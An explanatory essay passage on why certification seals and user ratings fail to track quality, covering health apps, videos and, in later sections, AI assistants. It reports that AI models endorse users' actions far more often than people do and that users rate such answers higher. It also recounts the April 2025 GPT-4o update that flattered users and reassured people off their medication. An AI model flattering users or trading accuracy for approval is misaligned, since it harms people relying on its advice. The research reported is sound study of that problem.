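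Approval in advance is less reliable for products that run on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change them afterward. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a paper about security checks in a marketplace for AI agents' add-ons, cites a study of more than 90,000 "skills" for Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. That study found weak vetting and showed that developers could change what a skill did after Amazon had approved it. The maker of a certified AI assistant can likewise edit its instructions or switch to another model without any change to its badge.

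### What the weak schemes had in common

Fees from the companies seeking certification are a good reason to distrust a certifier, but they don't account for all the failures. TRUSTe and Happtique both relied on such fees. BBBOnLine charged almost as much as TRUSTe, though, and its members had a much lower failure rate. Public bodies can also have reasons to approve apps readily. In September 2015, a month before the NHS library closed, the health secretary wanted a quarter of smartphone users to be routinely using NHS services through apps by the end of the next financial year.

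How the certifiers checked products explains more of the failures. TRUSTe relied largely on what site owners said about themselves, and the NHS library did the same on privacy. Happtique paid a professional laboratory, but the laboratory's tests missed passwords stored in plain text. The outsiders who found the faults simply used the product as a customer would and recorded what it sent or received. One developer did this with two apps in a matter of days, and Senate staff did it with one robot. According to the FTC's complaint, TRUSTe also had scanning software, but by New York's account it didn't run it on the relevant pages.

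The weak schemes were also poor at withdrawing approval. MaxMoolah kept its seal for more than a year, and NHS England withdrew apps quietly. TRUSTe revoked only two certifications in ten years, although it had 50 untrustworthy members among the most visited sites alone. Certifiers faced few consequences for mistakes, since TRUSTe's terms said users should not rely on its certifications and BBBOnLine's disclaimed liability. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligent approvals and publishing users' complaints about certified sites, so that outsiders could see whether anyone had acted on them.

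The better schemes used information that the applicant didn't supply. BBBOnLine could look at how a business had treated earlier customers, and its evaluators worked near the companies they assessed. Unannounced repeat checks should also help. ESRB's *Kids Seal Certified Products* describes biannual reviews and random spot checks after certification, although this is the certifier's own account. Happtique deserves some credit for how it handled its failure, because it suspended its whole list within days of a public complaint and said that its tests were at fault.

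But careful checking is slow, and businesses may not want it. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 privacy certificates. After Edelman finished a draft of his study, the BBB closed that seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. Its other seal, for reliability, involved less scrutiny and had about 50,000 members, which were somewhat less trustworthy.

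## Star ratings and reviews of health apps, videos and doctors

When researchers compared star ratings with expert scores for more than 2,000 health apps, the two were almost unrelated. The best-documented failure is an app that gave most people with high blood pressure a normal reading. User ratings do have advantages over careful certification, which is slow and covers few products. Because customers do the work, ratings are quick and cover nearly everything in an app store. They also come from people who have used the product, whereas TRUSTe skipped many of its annual reviews.

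### Four stars for an inaccurate app

AuraLife, a small Californian company, sold the Instant Blood Pressure app for up to $4.99 from June 2014. Users covered the phone's camera and light with a finger and held the phone against the chest to get a blood pressure reading without a cuff. According to Plante, O'Kelly and colleagues (2018), in *User experience of instant blood pressure*, people downloaded it more than 148,000 times and it earned over $600,000. It was among the 50 most downloaded apps in the whole iTunes store on 156 of its 421 days there. Its latest version averaged 4.0 stars when the app left the store in July 2015. Nobody has made public why it left.

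Plante's group tested the app that summer and autumn and published the results in March 2016. Adults at five clinics watched the maker's instruction videos, then took two readings with the app and two with a validated automatic cuff. The app's systolic reading (the higher of the two numbers) was wrong by 12.4 points on average, and its diastolic reading by 10.1. When the cuff showed high blood pressure (140/90 or above), the app's reading looked normal 78% of the time.

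An error of that size is enough to hide high blood pressure. A user whose true systolic pressure is 150 would appear to be below the threshold if the app gave a reading of 138. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so the user is unlikely to notice the error from how she feels.

AuraLife, the app's maker, argued that the study's method was faulty and its results invalid, and the lead researcher defended them, according to KQED's *Researchers find blood pressure app highly inaccurate CEO cries scientific misconduct*. The FTC also alleged that the app's readings were significantly less accurate than a cuff's. It obtained a judgment of $595,945, about as much as the app had earned, but suspended payment because the company didn't have the money. AuraLife admitted no wrongdoing and denied claiming that the app was as accurate as a cuff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newport company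 settles FTC suit that alleged deception about blood pressure app* (2016).

Reading the reviews wouldn't have helped a buyer much. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Consumers Beware* (2018) describes an analysis by the same researchers of 261 iTunes reviews written before the app left the store. Of these, 59% gave five stars, 42% praised the app's accuracy based on the reviewer's own experience, and only 10% mentioned inaccuracy.

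The app came with a disclaimer that it was for recreational use only, but 24 reviewers said they used it for medical purposes. Eleven were managing treatment for high blood pressure, one had kidney disease, and one was monitoring blood pressure after a heart transplant.

Medical training didn't seem to protect people either. Six reviewers said they worked in health care, and they gave the app 4.2 stars on average. Eleven others wrote that their doctor or nurse approved of it. Only two reported disapproval, and both gave the app one star. Anyone can claim to be a nurse in a review, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that many professionals judged the app as casually as everyone else.

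Plante and colleagues also looked at why people liked the app. Before using it, 81 of the clinic participants guessed their own blood pressure. Afterwards, before learning what the cuff had shown, they answered questions about the experience. Three-quarters had enjoyed the app and 52% thought it was accurate. The researchers then compared people whose reading was more than 10 points below their guess, within 10 points of it, or more than 10 points above it.

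All three groups believed about equally in the app's accuracy, so a surprising reading didn't make people more suspicious. But those with an unexpectedly high reading enjoyed the app less than those whose reading matched their guess. An accurate app, which would have to give more people bad news, might therefore earn lower ratings than an inaccurate one.

The evidence for that is limited. The groups had between 22 and 34 people, nobody in the study paid for the app or gave it a star rating, and an unexpectedly low reading didn't make people happier than an expected one. Bad news seems to have made people like the app somewhat less, but there is no sign that flattering readings made them like it more.

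*Smartphone Apps to Support Self-Management of Hypertension* found a few apps besides Instant Blood Pressure that measured blood pressure with only a phone, and none was approved as a validated medical device. It cites an earlier study by Kumar and colleagues in which users were especially likely to download such apps and rate them well.

### Stars against expert scores

The largest surveys used scores from companies that review health apps. Hyzy, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t judge a book or health app by its cover*, analysed 881 Android apps that ORCHA, a British company whose clients include much of the NHS, had assessed. At least two trained reviewers had answered about 300 questions on each app, most of them yes-or-no. The questions covered user experience, data privacy, and professional and clinical assurance. The correlations were as follows:

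| | Overall score | User experience | Clinical assurance | Data privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Downloads | −0.01 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.09 |

The eight apps with an average rating below two stars had a median overall score of 59, and the 608 apps with an average of four or more had a median of 60. Stars were more closely related to downloads (0.19) than to any measure of quality.

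de Chantal, Chagnon and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of User-Expert Gaps in Health App Ratings and Implications for Practice*, found much the same in 1,233 listings from the Apple and Google stores. A librarian and a clinical professional at the Canadian company Therappx had scored each app. Those scores and the number of reviews together explained only 2.7% of the variation in star ratings. Apps with more published studies behind them had, if anything, slightly lower ratings.

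Experts and users disagreed widely about some apps. Blood Pressure Tracker+ had 4.7 stars from 4,200 iPhone reviews, but the experts rated it 2.7 standard deviations lower than users did, relative to the other apps. Dexcom G6, which displays readings from a glucose sensor, had 2.4 stars from 6,000 Android reviews, but the experts rated it 3.6 standard deviations higher than users did.

De Chantal and colleagues also say that users and experts gave similar ratings to roughly 80% of apps. They counted ratings as similar unless one group rated the app above average, the other rated it below average, and the gap was at least 1.5 standard deviations. If the two sets of ratings were unrelated and both followed a bell curve, about 75% of apps would still count as similar.

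These two surveys warrant caution because ORCHA and Therappx both sell an alternative to star ratings, and both had staff among the researchers. Their scores are also imperfect, which could hide a real relationship between stars and quality. Therappx records whether an app has studies behind it but doesn't assess how good they are, and neither company's score measures how often an app's advice harms people.

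Research without that commercial interest has had similar results, though. In *The Landscape of Mobile Apps for Healthy Eating*, Zamora Zamorano, Déniz-García and colleagues had nutrition experts score the content of 19 diet apps that certifiers had already assessed. They found no correlation among the experts' scores, the Google Play ratings and the certifiers' scores. With 19 apps, they could have detected only a strong correlation, and apps that have passed a certifier probably differ less in quality than apps in general.

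*An App a Day will (Probably Not) Keep the Doctor Away* examined whether 220 apps in Apple's store had evidence for their claims. Only 44% were presented as having any, and more than 70% of those relied on evidence of low or very low quality. The audit also cites two earlier studies in which store ratings were unrelated to effectiveness but were related to functionality, appearance and ease of use.

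### Entering a dangerous value

The study that came closest to testing safety was published in 2016 by Karandeep Singh, David Bates and their colleagues, and is described in Gavin's *Few Mobile Health Apps Help the Patients Who Need Them Most*. It covered 137 apps for people with chronic conditions, all highly rated or recommended by experts. A clinician and a non-clinician reviewed each app, entering values that should cause alarm, such as extremely high blood pressure, very low blood sugar or a suicidal mood. Of the 121 apps that let users record such information, 28 (23%) responded appropriately.

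Singh concluded that store ratings are a poor guide both to an app's usability and to whether doctors would recommend it. Weak correlations were partly to be expected, because the apps were already among the best rated and a narrow range of ratings would shrink any correlation. But the 23% figure doesn't depend on a correlation, and it shows that most of these highly rated apps didn't react properly to a dangerous entry.

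Users who rated these apps would rarely have noticed the problem. Someone whose blood pressure is always normal can use a tracker every day for a year and never see how it responds to a reading of 250. Only a few users will find out, and as with other rare harms, their ratings hardly change the average.

Singh and his colleagues still considered ratings "a good place to start", provided that clinicians and patients also assess an app's clinical usefulness, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Research of mHealth Apps Reveals Significant Gaps in Quality* (2016). Ratings seem a reasonable way to exclude apps that crash or don't do what they promise, but they are much less useful for choosing among the rest.

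### What the number of reviews can show

The number of reviews was more informative than the star rating. De Chantal and colleagues divided their apps into four groups by number of reviews. The experts scored the most reviewed group about two-thirds of a standard deviation higher than the least reviewed group, a difference that users could find helpful.

The advantage came from better protection of users' data, greater ease of use and more published studies. On clinical content, the most reviewed group scored slightly lower than the least reviewed (2.0 against 2.1). Hyzy and colleagues found a similar but much weaker pattern, in which apps with more downloads scored slightly better on user experience and privacy and slightly worse on clinical assurance. MobiHealthNews' *Study: No correlation between privacy and consumer ratings for mental health apps* describes a study in which privacy was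 weakly related to downloads on Google's store but not to star ratings.

Popular apps probably come from bigger companies, which can afford designers and privacy lawyers. That fits the argument that large providers invest more because they have more to lose, but only for things that customers or regulators can readily check. Popularity was not associated with better clinical scores in either survey.

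### Who leaves a review

Instant Blood Pressure had 261 reviews, fewer than one for every 500 downloads, and the reviewers may have differed from other buyers in ways that affect the average rating. For example, the app gave no reading to 17 of 98 people in the clinic study, and buyers who had that problem had an obvious reason to complain. Buyers who got a falsely normal reading had no reason to complain and might well have left a grateful review.

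The same apps can also get different ratings from different groups of users. In the survey by de Chantal and colleagues, average ratings were 4.36 on Apple's store and 4.09 on Google's, although the experts scored the apps in the two stores about equally. The difference therefore more likely comes from who rates the apps, or how each store collects ratings, than from the apps.

Most ratings are also high. *Quality of Publicly Available Physical Activity Apps* found a median of 4.4 stars on Apple's store and 4.5 on Google's, with about a quarter of apps below 4. Yet shoppers treat four stars as a mark of quality. Plante and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90% of consumers were willing to download an app with at least four stars, compared with 50% for three stars and 15% for two. A four-star cutoff would keep 69% of the apps that Hyzy and colleagues studied, and the apps it would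 exclude scored about as well as the others.

Some reviews are fake. One of the first reviews of Instant Blood Pressure, from a user called ARCHIE1986, gave it five stars and called it "a breakthrough for blood pressure monitoring". The FTC alleged that the writer was Ryan Archdeacon, chief executive of the app's maker, AuraLife. It also said that two satisfied customers quoted on the company's website were relatives of its co-founder.

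The review is dated June 11, 2014, a week after the app went on sale. It acknowledged "some kinks", advised people with connection problems to try again, and praised the developer's commitment to improvement. So it reassured buyers about the fault they could see for themselves.

One five-star review can't explain a four-star average across 261 reviews. The review was of version 1.0.1, so it probably didn't count towards the 4.0 for the latest version. But early ratings can influence later ones, as the experiment with fake up-votes showed, and the FTC's complaint covers only what investigators could prove. De Chantal and colleagues mention other reports of developers manipulating reviews and star ratings. The FTC refers to a growing list of cases against companies that anonymously praised their own products.

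Genuine reviews can still be useful on matters that users can judge. Talekar, Arevalo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring User Experiences and Perceptions of Mental Health Mobile Apps*, analysed about 750 reviews of five top-rated apps for depression and anxiety. Reviewers valued convenience and easy access to help, but complained about design, missing features, technical support, subscription costs and privacy. The high average ratings concealed many of these complaints, which would matter to somebody about to pay for a subscription.

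Reviews can also show what clinical studies miss. Since October 2020, doctors in Germany have been able to prescribe certain approved apps at health insurers' expense. Uncovska, Freitag and colleagues (2023), in *Rating analysis and BERTopic modeling of consumer versus regulated mHealth app reviews*, compared users' experience of 15 prescribed apps with that of 50 ordinary ones. Kinast, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Say About Reimbursable Digital Therapeutics in Germany*, explain that reviews are worth studying even for approved apps because the manufacturers' studies don't fully show how people use an app in everyday life. For example, an app may work in a trial but help few people if most patients give up on it in the first week.

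Users sometimes rate apps lower than experts do. MobiHealthNews' *Study: Professional, consumer opinions differ on mental health app quality* describes a study in which 21 people with a history of mental health problems each used three well-known apps for three days. Their ratings disagreed with the professionals' more than half the time, and the professionals gave higher scores. The participants tried the apps for a study, whereas people who rate an app in a store have chosen it and may already like it.

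### Views and likes on videos

Osman, Mohamed and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is YouTube a reliable source of health-related information?* that anyone can upload a health video, and that YouTube has a lot of unverified content that may encourage unhealthy behaviour. Viewers see the numbers of views and likes before they watch, so these counts work much like app downloads and star ratings.

Whether those counts track quality seems to depend on the subject. *The Quality and Reliability of Online Videos as an Information Source*, a study of stroke-prevention videos in mainland China, found almost no relationship. Correlations with a short version of DISCERN were −0.11 for views and 0.03 for likes, and correlations with an overall quality score were −0.04 and −0.08. Views were strongly correlated with both likes (0.84) and shares (0.90), so a video's likes and shares add little information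 beyond its views.

More encouragingly, *YouTube as an information source in deep margin elevation* found that better videos had more views (0.42) and likes (0.43). Deep margin elevation is a technique for filling cavities that reach below the gum line. Few patients look it up by name, so many of the viewers were probably dentists or dental students who could tell a good demonstration from a bad one, which may explain the result.

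But better videos also had more dislikes (0.47), so at least part of the pattern was that good videos drew more attention. Length may matter too, because longer videos scored higher on quality in both studies (0.68 for the dental videos and 0.44 for the stroke videos). A longer video can cover more points, which raises its score even if it isn't more accurate about any of them.

In *Realfood and Cancer*, a study of videos about diet and cancer, likes had a correlation of 0.25 with DISCERN reliability scores, but no measure of popularity was significantly related to overall quality.

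Less accurate videos can even get higher ratings when viewers have already taken sides. *Quality Assessment of YouTube Videos as an Information Source for Testicular Torsion* describes an early study by Keelan and colleagues of videos about immunisation, from when YouTube still used star ratings. The 38% of videos that opposed immunisation had more views and a higher average rating than those that supported it, although 45% of the opposing videos contradicted the reference standards. People who search for a video against vaccines are likely to agree with what they find, so their high ratings mostly reflect that agreement.

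### What patients can judge about a doctor

Ratings of doctors and hospitals combine things a patient can observe with things she can't. She knows how long she waited, whether the doctor listened, and whether the explanation made sense. She can rate these better than an outside expert, and they matter for her health, since a patient who doesn't understand her treatment may not follow it. But the diagnosis is a credence good, because she seldom learns whether it was right.

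So ratings should be informative about medical quality where the parts of care that patients can see are correlated with the parts they can't. Patients notice a dirty ward, and dirt can spread infection, so hospitals with bad reviews for cleanliness may well be less safe. A doctor who rushes may miss a symptom the patient didn't have time to mention. The Berlin repair shops fit this pattern, because those with better ratings for friendliness and successful repairs also tended to overcharge less. There is less reason to expect charming doctors to be better at reading scans.

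Nearly all AI assistants answer within seconds, at any hour, and sound patient and polite. Complaints about waiting times and rudeness, which can help identify a badly run clinic, therefore do little to distinguish safe assistants from unsafe ones.

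## Experiments on how people rate AI advice

Nearly every assistant is quick and polite, so users have to rate them on something else. To find out what, researchers vary the advice, keep everything else as similar as they can, and compare the ratings. People usually rate accurate answers somewhat higher than inaccurate ones, but they also give higher ratings to answers that take their side, and this preference can outweigh a large difference in accuracy.

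### Answers that take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often 11 AI models endorsed something the user had done or wanted to do. Four of the models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The other seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers gave them three sets of messages:

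- 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people did.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong. Voters had found against the writer of every post in the set, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.
- 6,560 statements about actions that could harm the user or somebody else, such as faking a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of them.

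Overall, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to the paper. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because people endorsed 39% of the actions in the advice requests and the chart shows how far each model was above that rate. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of those actions, more than twice the human rate. Reddit voters may be harsher than a good adviser, but the researchers report that their results held up with verdicts from paid crowdworkers. The models, which include GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are now old.

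Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people, and registered their analysis plans in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit voters had judged to be in the wrong, and read either a sycophantic reply that took their side or a reply that agreed with the voters. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model in an eight-round live chat. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

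The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Experiment | Belief that one was right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the advice | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
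| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, sycophancy made people about 25% more certain they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Yet people trusted the sycophantic model 6% to 9% more.

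The quality bonus of 0.46 points on a seven-point scale corresponds to about 0.3 stars on a five-star scale, which is a large difference for an app store. In the earlier example of two equally pleasant assistants, the one that badly harmed ten times as many users was rated only 0.03 stars lower.

A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, so the influence came from the content of the reply. Participants who thought an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who thought a person had, but it swayed them just as much. Many described the sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair", which suggests they mistook its flattery for good judgement.

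These experiments mostly measured what people said they would do, after a single conversation, and all participants were in the United States. The researchers compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the gap may come from people disliking criticism. In the live chat, nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some participants may have deserved the support they got. The imagined conflicts did have a verdict, though, and participants still gave higher ratings to the replies that contradicted it.

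### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addressed two of these problems by adding a neutral AI and following people for longer. In one of its five studies, 1,364 people either had no AI or discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic AI consistently found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also felt increasingly understood by it. By the end, they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

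Another 500 people tried all three versions without labels and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, well above the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

So users can distinguish feeling understood from getting good advice when asked about each. In another of the studies, 391 people rated the kinds of support they got from a sycophantic or neutral AI. The sycophantic version scored much higher for recognising their strengths and considerably higher for showing care, but the two scored about the same for practical information. A single star rating combines all of these, so the assistant that offers more comfort will score higher even if users think its information is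 no better.

### Whether people want ever more agreement

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that people simply prefer flattery. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot, and made their final choice.

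The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't. Even so, talking to it moved people away from their leanings on average and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. The chatbot seems to have provided enough useful information to outweigh its bias.

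Participants also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weak evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best.

This result can be reconciled with Cheng's because the two studies compared different models. Cheng and colleagues compared a model that sided with the user about as often as commercial models do with one that disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical model with an exaggeratedly agreeable one. Both results make sense if users' approval rises with agreement until about the level of today's assistants and then levels off or falls. The subject also matters, since people have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in a stock market forecast.

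Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested several levels of agreement using one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth as it was. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. They then assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day week should become standard:

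| Version | Correct answers after pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

The version that put accuracy first got the lowest ratings, averaging 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Ratings for the sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly from those for the ordinary version, although the strongly sycophantic one changed nearly all its correct answers under pressure.

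These ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answers and participants had little chance to catch the model's errors. The accurate version may have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain couldn't separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. With only about 50 people per version, they could also have missed modest differences between the other three versions. But the study does show that an assistant can become far more likely to abandon the truth without users noticing in ordinary conversation.

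### Telling accurate medical answers from inaccurate ones

Medical questions do have right and wrong answers, and Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay people could tell the difference. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the AI answers, rating 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In the main experiment, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them:

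| Source of the answer | Rated as valid | Trust (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Accurate AI answers scored only 0.2 points higher on trust than inaccurate ones, and inaccurate AI answers scored about as well as the doctors' answers. The doctors on HealthTap wrote quickly, sometimes with typing errors, while the AI wrote smoothly. In another experiment, participants were right only about half the time when they guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer.

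GPT-3 is several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they also write better, so their remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot. Participants were imagining somebody else's problem, and the "low accuracy" answers included some that physicians were merely unsure about.

People did much better in a newer study. For Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland, judged 15 chatbot answers about five problems. On average, 75% of them agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, and 23% agreed that an inaccurate one was. Trust was about two points lower for inaccurate answers on a seven-point scale. The share who accepted the wrong answer varied considerably with the problem:

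| Problem | Called the wrong answer accurate | Unsure | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Child with a high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 23% | 42% |

More than half the participants failed to reject wrong advice about chest pain, where a mistake can be fatal. Neither age nor confidence in understanding health information was significantly related to how much people trusted an answer. The chatbot's tone had little influence, and disclaimers had mixed effects.

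The study probably overstates how well people spot inaccurate answers. The researchers had an AI tool write deliberately wrong answers, which may be easier to catch than an assistant's unintended mistakes. Participants also saw three answers about each problem, two accurate and one not, so they could notice which one contradicted the others. A real user normally sees one answer. The researchers, not clinicians, decided which answers were accurate, and they didn't vary the order.

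Suppose that one assistant gives wrong answers to 5% of medical questions and another to 15%. If each wrong answer lowers a rating by about 1.3 stars out of five, the equivalent of Denecke and Gabarron's two-point drop, the worse assistant would average 0.13 stars less. With the 0.2-point gap in the study by Shekar and colleagues, it would average only 0.02 stars less. If it also got the 0.3-star bonus for agreeing with users, it would have the higher rating in both cases, despite being wrong three times as often. The comparison is rough because trust isn't the same as a star rating and the bonus was measured on personal conflicts, not medical questions.

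In the study by Shekar and colleagues, physicians who didn't know the source rated AI and doctors' answers about equally, while a separate group who knew the source rated the AI answers significantly lower. Expert scores are therefore a fairer measure when the experts don't know who wrote each answer.

Lay people aren't always wrong to like AI answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that people often judged AI answers to be more complete, informative or helpful than physicians' answers. Clinicians generally found no major harmful errors in the AI answers, although in one study physicians rated a few of ChatGPT's answers as potentially harmful.

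### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

These experiments all used small samples of volunteers. In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally ran a much bigger one when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which it scores a model's answers using several "reward signals" and makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had reason to expect this to help, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

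*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI tested a new model. Engineers had narrowed many candidates to a few that scored well on intelligence and safety. Automated tests looked good, and the company then ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and those who got it were more likely to come back every day.

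The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers gave more weight to the measured approval of users than to the opinion of a few experienced testers.

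The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users started complaining almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Fortune reported on a screenshot in which ChatGPT encouraged someone who felt like both "god" and a "prophet". According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, ChatGPT also reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication. Late Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

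OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as sycophancy as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would put more weight on long-term satisfaction.

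The promise about long-term satisfaction may not help much, because people in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues stayed satisfied with sycophantic AI for three weeks. Blocking a launch when separate tests find a problem is more likely to help, since it doesn't depend on users noticing the problem.

Users approved of HH more than the models it was tested against and came back to it more often, but it gave worse advice. Star ratings and conversation counts measure that same approval and repeat use. Neither OpenAI nor the reporters have published the size of HH's lead, and the account of the A/B tests comes from four employees. But OpenAI had reason to play down the mistake, so its admission that users liked the model is credible.

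### Which failures crowds notice

Users complained within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update. This is some evidence that users help keep bad assistants in check, because public complaints caught a problem that the company's measurements had missed.

Public complaints and ratings differ partly because they come from different people. In an A/B test, the person being flattered judges the answer. When a screenshot of the answer spreads on social media, thousands of people with no stake in the flattery see it, and they can recognize that encouraging someone who thinks they are a prophet is a bad idea. Star ratings miss this outside view because they come only from the person who got the advice.

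The complaints were also mostly about a sudden and obvious change of style. OpenAI restored an earlier version, known as GG, which its chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged was also too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG was the default again until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less validating GPT-5, and it faced no comparable backlash in those months.

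Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. Rare harms like these don't show up in an average rating, though the cases don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises, and they aren't all tied to one version. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

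In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied how people recognise sycophancy, using 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, mostly about ChatGPT. Some users spotted stock phrases such as "Fantastic" or "Absolutely phenomenal question". Others tested the assistant on something they already knew, compared its answer with another source, or noticed that it contradicted itself when they rephrased the question. One person running a startup deliberately proposed weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them all.

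All of these methods except spotting stock phrases require knowledge or effort. A woman asking about a swollen calf doesn't already know the answer, and she may not ask twice. Stock phrases are also the easiest part of flattery to remove. A company could respond to complaints by training its assistant to stop calling questions brilliant, while the assistant still agreed with users who think their pain is just a pulled muscle.

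Crowds therefore seem good at catching failures that are sudden, absurd or visible to outsiders, but much worse at catching plausible, welcome answers with errors that only an expert would see. Some users don't regard sycophancy as a failure. Noshin and colleagues found that some people coping with trauma or isolation deliberately sought affirming answers.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Psychiatrists and researchers who tested both models found GPT-5 better at handling mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. After complaints, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. According to the Free Press Journal, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week GPT-4o went offline. More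 than 33% of the posts described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion.

OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day by then, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, and that several wrongful death lawsuits named it.

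GPT-4o was once the most used assistant in the world because it was the default. Its share shrank to almost nothing after OpenAI made another model the default and limited GPT-4o to paying customers. Neither its early popularity nor its later decline is much evidence of how safe it was. Its remaining users were unusually devoted, so it might well have had an excellent star rating in a marketplace.

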